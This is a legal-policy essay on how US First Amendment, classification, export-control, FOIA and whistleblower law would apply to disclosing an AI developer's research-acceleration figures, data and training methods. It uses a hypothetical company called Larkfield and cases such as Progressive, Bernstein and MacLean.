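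The First Amendment can also protect people who publish leaked information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union negotiators. The Supreme Court protected the broadcast, 6 to 3, because the host had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A reporter who received Larkfield's true speed-up from an employee could make a strong argument for publishing it. Her argument for publishing the training code would be weaker, because the Court did not decide whether the same protection extends to trade secrets. Larkfield could still sue the employee if leaking either one broke a confidentiality agreement.

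### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* is the closest case to a ban on publishing a privately discovered technical method. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without access to classified documents, used interviews and public sources to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to publish his article in April 1979, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The government argued that even Morland's "original work product" could be Restricted Data, because Congress had meant such information to be "classified at birth", according to a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal.

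In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on March 9, after hearing from both sides. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. He knew of no earlier order like it, and wrote that this "notoriety is not to be sought". But according to passages in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, he feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war, which would make the right to publish worthless.

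Warren found that the article fell under the Atomic Energy Act and also met Stewart's test. He explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), his ruling on the magazine's motion to reconsider, that he would therefore have granted the injunction even without the act. The magazine argued that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public, but Warren kept the injunction in place.

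On appeal, the magazine asked the Seventh Circuit to rule that Warren had acted improperly and that the act's secrecy provisions were unconstitutionally broad and vague. In September, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit had not ruled on either question when *The Progressive* went to press with its November issue, and it never did. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine had been silenced for six months and nineteen days.

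Other judges don't have to follow Warren's decision, and its facts were unusual. Congress had passed a law covering the information, everyone knew what the weapon could do, and Warren believed the article might help another country build one. No such law covers Larkfield's technical method, and the damage it could do is much harder to establish. The argument for restricting the headline measure would be even weaker. Warren's case also shows that an injunction can become useless once someone else publishes the information.

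### Secrecy orders on patents

In the 1970s, the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act to order Davida and the Seattle engineers to keep their inventions secret. The act has produced far more secrecy and much less litigation than the Atomic Energy Act's provisions on private work. If a defense agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order ordinarily lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can seek compensation from the government.

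About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from roughly 5,100 in 2010, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover inventions the government paid for, so the total is much higher than the number of private inventors the government has silenced.

Courts have barely considered whether secrecy orders are constitutional, so the large number of orders doesn't prove that they are. An inventor chooses to apply for a patent, hoping for a legal monopoly in return for disclosing the invention. That makes a secrecy order easier to defend than an order against Morland, who wanted nothing from the government. The act couldn't cover Larkfield's speed-up figure, because the figure isn't an invention.

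### Code that people read and computers run

In 1978 the Justice Department's constitutional lawyers concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required private cryptographers to get permission before sharing their ideas. The government kept enforcing them. When Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department told him he needed a license.

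Bernstein sued in 1995. A district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, and a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999. That September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened the encryption rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a ruling on the new rules. Lawyers can still use the panel's reasoning, but it isn't binding precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit.

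Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The decision still binds lower federal courts in the circuit's four states. But the judges also said that courts should consider what the code can do, and they did not decide how far the government could restrict it. They sent the dispute over the licensing rules back to a lower court because the government had just changed those rules.

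In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

The disputes over gun files have also centered on this mixture of speech and function. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether the arms rules applied, and the company sued in 2015. The next year the Fifth Circuit refused to lift the restriction during the lawsuit, because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company. It didn't decide whether the files were protected speech.

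The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states persuaded a court to block it. In 2020 the government moved many of these files under the Commerce Department's export rules, which still restrict some of them after publication. Defense Distributed has also challenged a New Jersey law that restricts who may receive such files. The government kept the files under restriction for years without first winning a final ruling on the First Amendment question, and the same could happen to Larkfield.

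An essay explaining Larkfield's training technique would resemble a scientific paper. Ready-to-run training code would be closer to the DVD program or the gun files, so a law limited to the code would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### Would classifying AI research be a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support classifying dangerous AI research but doubt that courts would easily allow it. They argue that enforcing classification against private researchers would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but in 2025 it had no comparable demonstration for AI. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives the government something more concrete to cite, but it would still have to show that publishing a particular method would cause direct, immediate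 and irreparable damage.

They think a licensing system for releasing AI models would be easier to defend. Officials would need clear standards and have to decide promptly. A developer could challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it.

The argument about classification depends heavily on how the government enforces a restriction. A judge's order against publishing is a prior restraint, but a fine afterward usually isn't. In the Pentagon Papers case, some justices who refused to stop publication suggested that the government might prosecute the newspapers later. A law punishing publication because of its subject would still ordinarily face strict scrutiny, but the government might not have to prove immediate harm. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful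 conflict resolution without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Congress might therefore do better with narrow penalties than with a system for approving research papers.

Mark and Scher also argue that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They reason that engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, while nobody discusses trillions of parameters one at a time, and the weights give instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. This overstates the precedent, because the panel expressly left object code undecided, since Snuffle, the program at issue, was source code. They also write that the government withdrew the case, but the court withdrew its own opinion.

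A file doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because people can't read it. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital film file, but the film is speech. A better argument against protecting model weights is that a film file carries a message its makers chose, while weights mostly make a program work. A researcher who published weights for others to study could answer that she was sharing scientific evidence. Courts might avoid settling this by treating weights as partly speech and considering what the weights can do, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD decryption program. The government could often win under that approach too.

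Mark and Scher suggest that research done by companies might get less protection than academic research. This seems doubtful if the only difference is the company's profit motive. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of which drugs doctors prescribed, or using them for marketing. The Court was skeptical of the argument that the records were just a commodity. Larkfield's supporting data also consists of business records, but that doesn't put it outside the First Amendment.

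### When the government makes a company report

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose this, and courts later applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard to many factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to notices about abortion at crisis pregnancy centers, because the subject was far from "uncontroversial". Companies have since used that word to challenge laws on other subjects.

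X Corp., which runs the social network X, persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block part of a California reporting law in 2024. The law required platforms to report to the state how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote the opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* for a unanimous panel, which applied strict scrutiny. In a passage quoted by AEI, the panel objected that companies had to recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State". It also reasoned, in a passage excerpted on Eric Goldman's blog, that a company's opinions on such subjects don't become commercial speech just because they appear in its content policy.

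The same court has been more willing to uphold laws that require companies to disclose business facts. Oregon requires drug companies to report their costs, revenue and profit for any drug that costs at least $100 a month and has risen in price by 10 percent or more in a year, and to explain the increase. Judge Lucy Koh's August 2025 opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny because it concerned economic information about products on the market. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted several of the numerical disclosures but thought that making companies explain their pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

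Oregon publishes the reports but must withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and the state had disclosed none of them. In February 2026, the companies' trade association, PhRMA, asked the Supreme Court to hear its First Amendment claim and its objection that publishing a trade secret would destroy the secret's value (PhRMA 2026).

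On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a more detailed line in a ruling on California's climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that these reports were commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to predict how climate change might affect a company's business, and found both probably unconstitutional. The ruling was preliminary, and the panel was divided, according to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

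The first major test for AI concerns a California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* standard, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he warned xAI might still win later. On November 18, a Ninth Circuit panel seemed skeptical of xAI's appeal and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

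Larkfield's share of tasks led by AI resembles a company's data on its own emissions, because it describes past operations. The speed-up figure is less straightforward, since it compares a real quarter with a hypothetical one without AI. Both figures are also less closely tied to a sale than a drug price is, because Larkfield may never sell its internal research agents. The government could answer that investors want to know how fast the company is improving its products.

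### Four rules for Larkfield

A law forbidding AI developers to publish any measure of research acceleration would probably fail a First Amendment challenge, because it would single out true statements on a subject of intense public debate and Larkfield would be disclosing its own information. If Larkfield needed an official's approval before publishing, the law would also be a prior restraint. The government could cite the Twitter case and offer to let companies publish broad ranges, but it would still need evidence that the exact figure causes serious harm. The claim that a foreign government might spend more on AI after reading the figure of 1.4 is a guess about how readers will react.

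A ban on publishing technical methods is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it is narrow. Congress could cover only code or instructions that would let another developer reproduce a specified dangerous capability, and punish publication afterward rather than block it in advance. The government would have to show why the particular method is dangerous and why secrecy would still help. A ban on "advanced AI research" would cover too much harmless work. Existing export rules mostly avoid the constitutional question because they exclude published technology. The secrecy rules for nuclear plants do apply to companies' own security plans, but they are part of a licensing system that AI lacks.

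A confidentiality condition in a contract, such as one covering research that the Defense Department pays for, is easier to enforce because Larkfield agreed to it. If Larkfield promised to keep the testers' estimate of 2.5 confidential in order to receive it, that promise is easier to enforce for the same reason.

The First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach to its contracts, however. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups adopt its views on prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS abroad, because the condition reached beyond the funded program. Larkfield could cite that case against a clause covering its privately funded quarterly reports. A vague clause is risky for the government even if it covers only the funded project. In 1991 a federal district court sided with Stanford University against a contract that let health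 officials control the publication of preliminary findings from artificial heart research.

A duty to report privately would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered facts about Larkfield's own work. Congress should let the company use and explain its own definition of "led", at least until the industry agrees on one, because prescribing wording on a disputed subject invites comparison with *X Corp*. Congress should be more careful about requiring the company to predict how faster research will affect society.

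Keeping the reports confidential helps a reporting law survive a First Amendment challenge but doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately report their major donors, partly because the state collected far more than it used in its investigations. That case concerned freedom of association, which task ratings don't threaten in the same way, but an AI agency should still be able to explain why it needs each field. It should also leave Larkfield free to publish whatever it files. If Congress barred the company from publishing its own figures, it would turn an ordinary reporting law into a ban on speech, and Larkfield could cite *Butterworth* to challenge it.

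## Whether these controls spare oversight compared with classification

A confidentiality rule can survive a First Amendment challenge and still hide Larkfield's data from the people who ought to check it. Supporters of controls milder than classification argue that they hide less. This is usually true of any one document, because more people can read it and a federal employee who exposes wrongdoing in it has better legal protection. But officials can apply the milder controls to far more documents, often with no end date and little outside review.

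The table compares classification with six milder regimes. One of them, Sensitive Security Information (SSI), is a marking that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses for details of how it protects air travel and other transportation. The table omits UCNI, which works much like SGI but covers only government information; industry sharing centers, which rely on contracts; and California's AI summaries, which resemble Form PF.

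| | Classification | CUI | SGI | SSI | Export rules (EAR) | CSI | Form PF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Officials with original authority, then staff who apply their decisions | Agency staff, if a law or policy permits control | NRC staff and licensees | TSA; its administrator has the final say | BIS, by public list or private letter | The Fed's rule covers it automatically | Section 404 covers every filing |
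| Whom it binds | People with access; some criminal laws reach anyone | Agencies, and outsiders who sign agreements | Anyone who produces or receives it | TSA staff, airlines, airports and others the rule names | Anyone who exports the technology | The bank and anyone it tells | Agencies that receive filings |
| Congress | Members; staff need clearances | Yes | Responsible committees | Authorized committees | Responsible committees, in confidence | Exemption 8 is no barrier | Yes, in confidence |
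| Courts | Judges; lawyers usually need clearances | Yes | Some parties, with a need to know | Some civil litigants, after a background check | No license needed for Americans | Facts; opinions if the need outweighs the harm | Cases that the government or SEC brings |
| State regulators | Mostly officials with clearances | With a lawful government purpose | With a need to know | With a need to know | No license needed for Americans | State bank supervisors, by arrangement | No direct route |
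| Press | No | Through FOIA | No | Older records, on request | Yes, if the company publishes | No | Industry totals; advisers may talk |
| Independent researchers | Only with clearances | With a lawful government purpose | With a background check and a need to know | With a need to know | Foreign researchers may need a license | Rarely | Industry totals; advisers may talk |
| Federal whistleblowers who go to the press | No protection | Protection, unless a statute forbids the disclosure | Unsettled | Protection, since *MacLean* | Unsettled for license files | Probably no protection | Unsettled |
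| Expiry | Date or event set at the start; default ten years | No general default | When it stops meeting the criteria | After three years on request, unless the Secretary objects in writing | When BIS ends the control or the technology becomes public | None | None |
| Penalties | Prison, fines, dismissal | Depend on the underlying law | Civil and criminal | Civil penalties and dismissal, but no prison | Up to 20 years in prison | Prosecution of examiners; penalties for banks | Discipline or prosecution of officials who leak |

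Controls short of classification can carry heavier penalties than classification does. Someone who willfully exports controlled technology without a license can get 20 years in prison. Publishing classified information about American codes carries a maximum of ten, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014).

### Access without a clearance

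Suppose the Commerce Department independently rates a sample of Larkfield's tasks and writes an analysis, and New York's new AI office asks to see it. If the analysis is CUI, the department can send it under a sharing agreement, and the state's staff can read it on their own computers once those computers meet the security standard.

If the analysis is Secret, New York needs an approved place to keep the document and employees with clearances, which a federal agency has to sponsor. In practice, the office might send one cleared official to read it in a federal building. She could not then tell her colleagues what was wrong with Larkfield's ratings.

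Courts can also handle unclassified material more easily. If Larkfield's investors sue over a false speed-up figure, a judge can let both sides' lawyers read a CUI document under an order not to disclose it. If the evidence is classified, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge can't override a valid claim of that privilege, however much the investors need the evidence, but can override the bank examination privilege.

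These advantages depend on agencies agreeing to share information. In the spent-fuel dispute, the NRC delayed a public report for months over information that wasn't classified.

### The air marshal's text message

Whistleblowers provide the best evidence for the milder regimes. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

On July 26, 2003, the Department of Homeland Security warned that al Qaeda was planning to hijack airliners, perhaps before the end of the summer. TSA briefed all its air marshals, including Robert MacLean in Las Vegas, on the plot. A few days later it sent him a text message canceling every overnight mission from Las Vegas until early August.

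MacLean thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long nonstop ones. A supervisor told him that TSA wanted to save money on hotels. The office of the department's inspector general told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter at MSNBC, and several members of Congress protested after the story appeared. TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

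TSA didn't identify MacLean as the source until it investigated a television appearance in which he, in disguise, criticized the marshals' dress code. Colleagues recognized his voice, and he admitted to the earlier disclosure. TSA fired him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI, then issued an order declaring that the text message had been SSI. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2008). The court required only substantial evidence for TSA's findings and deferred to the agency's reading of its own rules.

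His job depended on a different law, the federal whistleblower statute, which protects an employee who discloses what he reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", or disclosures of information that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. Classified information falls under the second exception.

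MacLean conceded that TSA's regulations prohibited his disclosure, so the justices had to decide whether a regulation counts as "law". All nine agreed that it doesn't. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, once in the sentence at issue, but wrote only "law" in the exception. He also reasoned that if regulations counted, any agency could escape the statute by writing a rule against whistleblowing.

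The government argued that the Homeland Security Act itself prohibited the disclosure. The act provides that TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosing information if the agency "decides" that disclosure would be "detrimental to the security of transportation". The Court rejected the government's argument 7 to 2. Roberts wrote that the act authorizes TSA to prohibit disclosures but doesn't itself prohibit them. The government had conceded that the act didn't require TSA to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as he didn't name the flights.

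Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented because she thought Congress had prohibited the disclosure when it ordered TSA to write the rules. She noted that Congress could reverse the result by keeping the same text and adding only "and such disclosures are prohibited". Roberts suggested that Congress could also make TSA's rules override the whistleblower statute, or exempt TSA from it entirely, as it has exempted the FBI and CIA. He also suggested that the President could forbid disclosure of the same information by executive order.

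The government had warned that MacLean's reading would leave secrecy to the judgment of 60,000 TSA employees. The concern is serious because a marshal who sees one text message doesn't know what other precautions the agency has taken. But here the disclosure led TSA to correct a decision that its inspector general's office had said nobody could change.

The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean almost nine years after TSA fired him, and he still had to prove his case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. A judge there ruled for him in November 2015, according to Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015). TSA fired him again in March 2019 over allegations that included inappropriate posts on a message board for air marshals, according to Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for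 Second Time* (2019).

### What *MacLean* would mean for AI data

Suppose a Commerce Department analyst learns that her superiors told Congress Larkfield's speed-up was 1.4 when their file put it at 2.5, and she gives the file's figure to a reporter. A CUI marking alone wouldn't remove her whistleblower protection, because the marking isn't a statute and the executive order that established CUI doesn't specifically require secrecy for her file. If her superiors had properly classified the figure, she could safely take it to an inspector general but not to the reporter.

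She would be in much more danger if she leaked Larkfield's training code. The Trade Secrets Act would probably cover the code, and because the Act is a statute, a court could well find that the leak was "specifically prohibited by law".

The effect of any new AI secrecy statute would depend on similarly small differences in wording. Under the draft modeled on section 147, an agency "shall prohibit" certain disclosures. An employee could argue that, as in *MacLean*, the prohibition comes from the agency rather than Congress. The government would answer that the draft describes the information in more detail than the Homeland Security Act does. Congress should settle the point in the text. It could forbid federal employees to leak technical methods while stating that the whistleblower statute still protects disclosures about false or concealed headline measures.

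*MacLean* would not protect Larkfield's engineers, because the statute covers only federal employees. An engineer can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. If she tells a reporter, Larkfield can usually fire and sue her. The claim that milder controls don't interfere with public whistleblowing is therefore much truer for the agency than for the company.

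### How TSA used its marking

Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration power over sensitive air security information in 1974, after a series of hijackings. Officials widened the category after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and again after September 11, when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the marking. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that TSA had no guidance on what qualified as sensitive security information or who could designate it. TSA also didn't keep track of marked documents or review whether they still needed protection.

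The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform began investigating after a department lawyer accused one of its members, Representative Jason Chaffetz, of unlawfully releasing SSI. In July 2011 Chaffetz had made public parts of a TSA presentation on airport security breaches. The committee replied that the rules don't bind Congress. Andrew Colsky, a former director of TSA's SSI Office, thought the presentation might not qualify as SSI, because it consisted of totals that were useless to an enemy and facts that were already public.

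The report by the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat found that TSA had withheld information as SSI when it didn't qualify. In one case, news organizations requested video of Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. The SSI Office found nothing sensitive in it, but senior officials overruled the office, and TSA released the video with his pat-down blurred. Colsky also testified that officials put "extreme pressure" on his office to mark embarrassing records about body scanners as SSI.

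TSA also published information that its specialists wanted to protect. Its public affairs staff told reporters when air marshals had been on particular flights, although TSA had fired MacLean for disclosing information about marshals' deployments. In 2008 the staff posted body-scanner images that the SSI Office had designated as SSI. When a privacy group later requested scanner images, the department withheld 2,000.

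Some of these decisions may have been sensible. TSA's administrator said disclosing marshals' actions on one flight had security benefits, and the public had good reason to want to see what the scanners showed. MacLean's disclosure was also more useful to a hijacker than a press release about a flight that had already landed, because it revealed an upcoming gap. But officials often made these exceptions without the written explanation that the rules required, so the SSI Office couldn't tell what it should still protect.

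Colsky, the committee's main witness, admitted that some of his account of the scanner records was secondhand. Emails support the stories about the video and the posted images. The inspector general also accused TSA of "abusing its stewardship" of SSI, according to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is an advocacy group that supported MacLean in the Supreme Court. POGO's *The Fight Against Pseudo-Classification* reports that the department told the Merit Systems Protection Board that the board's own opinion in MacLean's case was SSI. The department allowed the opinion's release after MacLean's lawyer protested.

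Much of this happened while a written rule already banned using SSI to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. The draft AI law's ban on hiding errors would therefore need someone outside the agency to enforce it. TSA had improved its training and procedures by 2013, but the committee warned that political appointees could still bypass the specialists.

If an AI agency behaved the same way, it could announce that Larkfield's speed-up had fallen to 1.2 and withhold the next quarter's rise to 2.5 as sensitive. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. To prevent this, Congress should require the agency to publish every quarter's figure on a fixed date.

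### Whether classification has better safeguards

Only designated officials can make an original classification decision. There were 2,362 of them in fiscal 2011, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Agencies set a duration of ten years or less in 70 percent of original classification decisions. CUI has no comparable cap on the number of people who may apply its markings.

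The cap is less strict than it looks because once an official decides that a certain kind of information is Secret, other employees can mark every document that contains it. The government calls this derivative classification. infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones for fiscal 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one.

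Classification guides tell these employees what to mark and for how long. The Information Security Oversight Office inspected nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and a defense research agency and found eight deficient, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. One did not properly specify when to declassify information. Nine guides are a small sample, but Commerce is the department most likely to hold Larkfield's report.

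Outsiders can also challenge classification without going to court. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document, and someone who loses the agency's internal appeal can usually go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel, made up of officials from several agencies, can overrule the agency that classified the document, though appeals can take years. Employees who think a document shouldn't be classified can also appeal to the panel.

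People who already hold a CUI document can challenge its marking, and the National Archives can settle some of these disputes. A reporter who has never seen the document can't use this process and has to file a FOIA request and perhaps sue. SSI had no regular review when GAO examined it in 2005, which is partly why Congress adopted the three-year release rule the following year. That rule would be a good model for AI data if Congress shortened the period.

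Whether a middle tier improves oversight overall depends partly on what officials would have done without it, which more review of each document wouldn't settle. Suppose an agency has 1,000 documents on AI research. Without a middle tier, it classifies 50 and leaves 950 uncontrolled. With one, it classifies only 20 but marks 400 as sensitive. The new tier makes 30 documents easier to share and 370 harder. Supporters of milder controls tend to focus on documents like the 30, while critics such as Aftergood worry about those like the 370.

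Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers for CUI or SSI. The committee recommended that agencies track and report their use of such labels, which would at least make the calculation possible. For Larkfield's original report, the comparison favors the critics more clearly. The government can't classify work that Larkfield did with its own money, so a new restriction would apply to a report that would otherwise be open.

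### *Milner*, *Argus Leader* and the FOIA exemptions

To a reporter, a marking matters less than whether a FOIA exemption supports it. Two Supreme Court decisions changed how much agencies and companies can withhold.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a Puget Sound resident asked for maps and data on explosives stored at a Navy base in Washington State, including how far damage from an accidental explosion might reach. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For about thirty years, many courts had let agencies use that exemption to withhold internal records that might help someone break the law or defeat security. The Supreme Court held, 8 to 1, that it covers only matters such as hiring, pay and discipline.

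After *Milner*, an agency could no longer use Exemption 2 to withhold an unclassified document on the ground that it would help an attacker. The Court pointed to other options, including classifying the record, asking Congress for a statute, or using the exemption for law enforcement records.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made it easier for agencies to withhold companies' information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country received in food stamps. Lower courts had long treated a company's information as confidential under Exemption 4 only with proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test, 6 to 3. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep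 it private. The justices didn't decide whether the promise is always necessary.

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, agencies must still foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before they withhold information, unless another law prohibits its disclosure. In 2022 the Second Circuit applied this requirement to Exemption 4 by asking whether release would foreseeably harm the company's commercial interests. That approach may restore part of the older test.

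Under these rules, Larkfield has a good claim to Exemption 4 if it has always kept its own speed-up estimate private. If it published 1.4 last quarter and then files 2.5 in secret, a reporter can argue that Larkfield doesn't customarily keep such figures private. A company that has never published anything is in a stronger position than one that used to be open, so the rules give companies a bad incentive to publish nothing.

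An estimate that Commerce Department staff produce themselves is harder to withhold. Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtains from someone else, so it would protect only the parts that revealed Larkfield's data. Exemption 5 might cover the estimate while it was part of advice on a pending decision. After the decision, an official worried about national security could rely on little except Exemption 1, unless a confidentiality statute applied. The government used Exemption 1 for the White House testing framework.

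This is a good argument for a middle tier, since a narrow statute with an expiry date could keep officials from classifying the estimate. But Exemption 3 is only as narrow as the statute it relies on. Under a broad statute, a judge would have little reason to ask whether releasing a particular figure would cause harm.

### Placing the three layers

Larkfield's headline measure needs no secrecy regime. Congress should require the company to report the share of tasks led by AI and its estimated speed-up, and have the agency publish both. Publication would warn the public when the pace changed most, and the speed-up figure wouldn't help foreign governments copy anything. The most serious objection is that if the speed-up jumped from 1.4 to 2.5 in one quarter, a foreign government would learn that something new had worked and which company to spy on. But by Arnold's own argument, foreign intelligence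 services already target these companies. If officials had evidence that a particular jump was dangerous to reveal, Congress could let them delay publication for 60 days and require them to explain the delay to the responsible committees.

The supporting data belongs in the confidential filing modeled on Form PF, which leaves Larkfield free to publish. Officials should mark the sensitive portions separately, and most of the protection should end after two years. Critics can reasonably object that a confidential filing helps only if the regulator acts on it, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too slowly. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a few independent researchers bound by the same duty of confidentiality rate a sample of tasks and publish whether they agree with Larkfield's figure.

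The technical method should stay out of the filing. Trade secret law already lets Larkfield protect it from employees and competitors, which is enough for most methods. If a method would give a foreign military a significant advantage and no foreign developer has it, BIS could add an export-control entry for that method. American auditors, courts and state officials could still see it without a clearance.

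Arnold could correctly object that neither trade secret law nor an export rule stops a foreign intelligence service from breaking into Larkfield's computers, and that the export rules let Larkfield publish the method whenever it likes. Classifying the government's copies wouldn't secure Larkfield's computers either, so the remedy for theft is a security requirement, with SGI-style protection for the company's security plans. Publication is a more realistic worry with developers that routinely release their methods. For them, Congress might need a narrow ban on publishing specified dangerous methods, and the government would have to show in court that foreign developers didn't already have the method it wanted to suppress.
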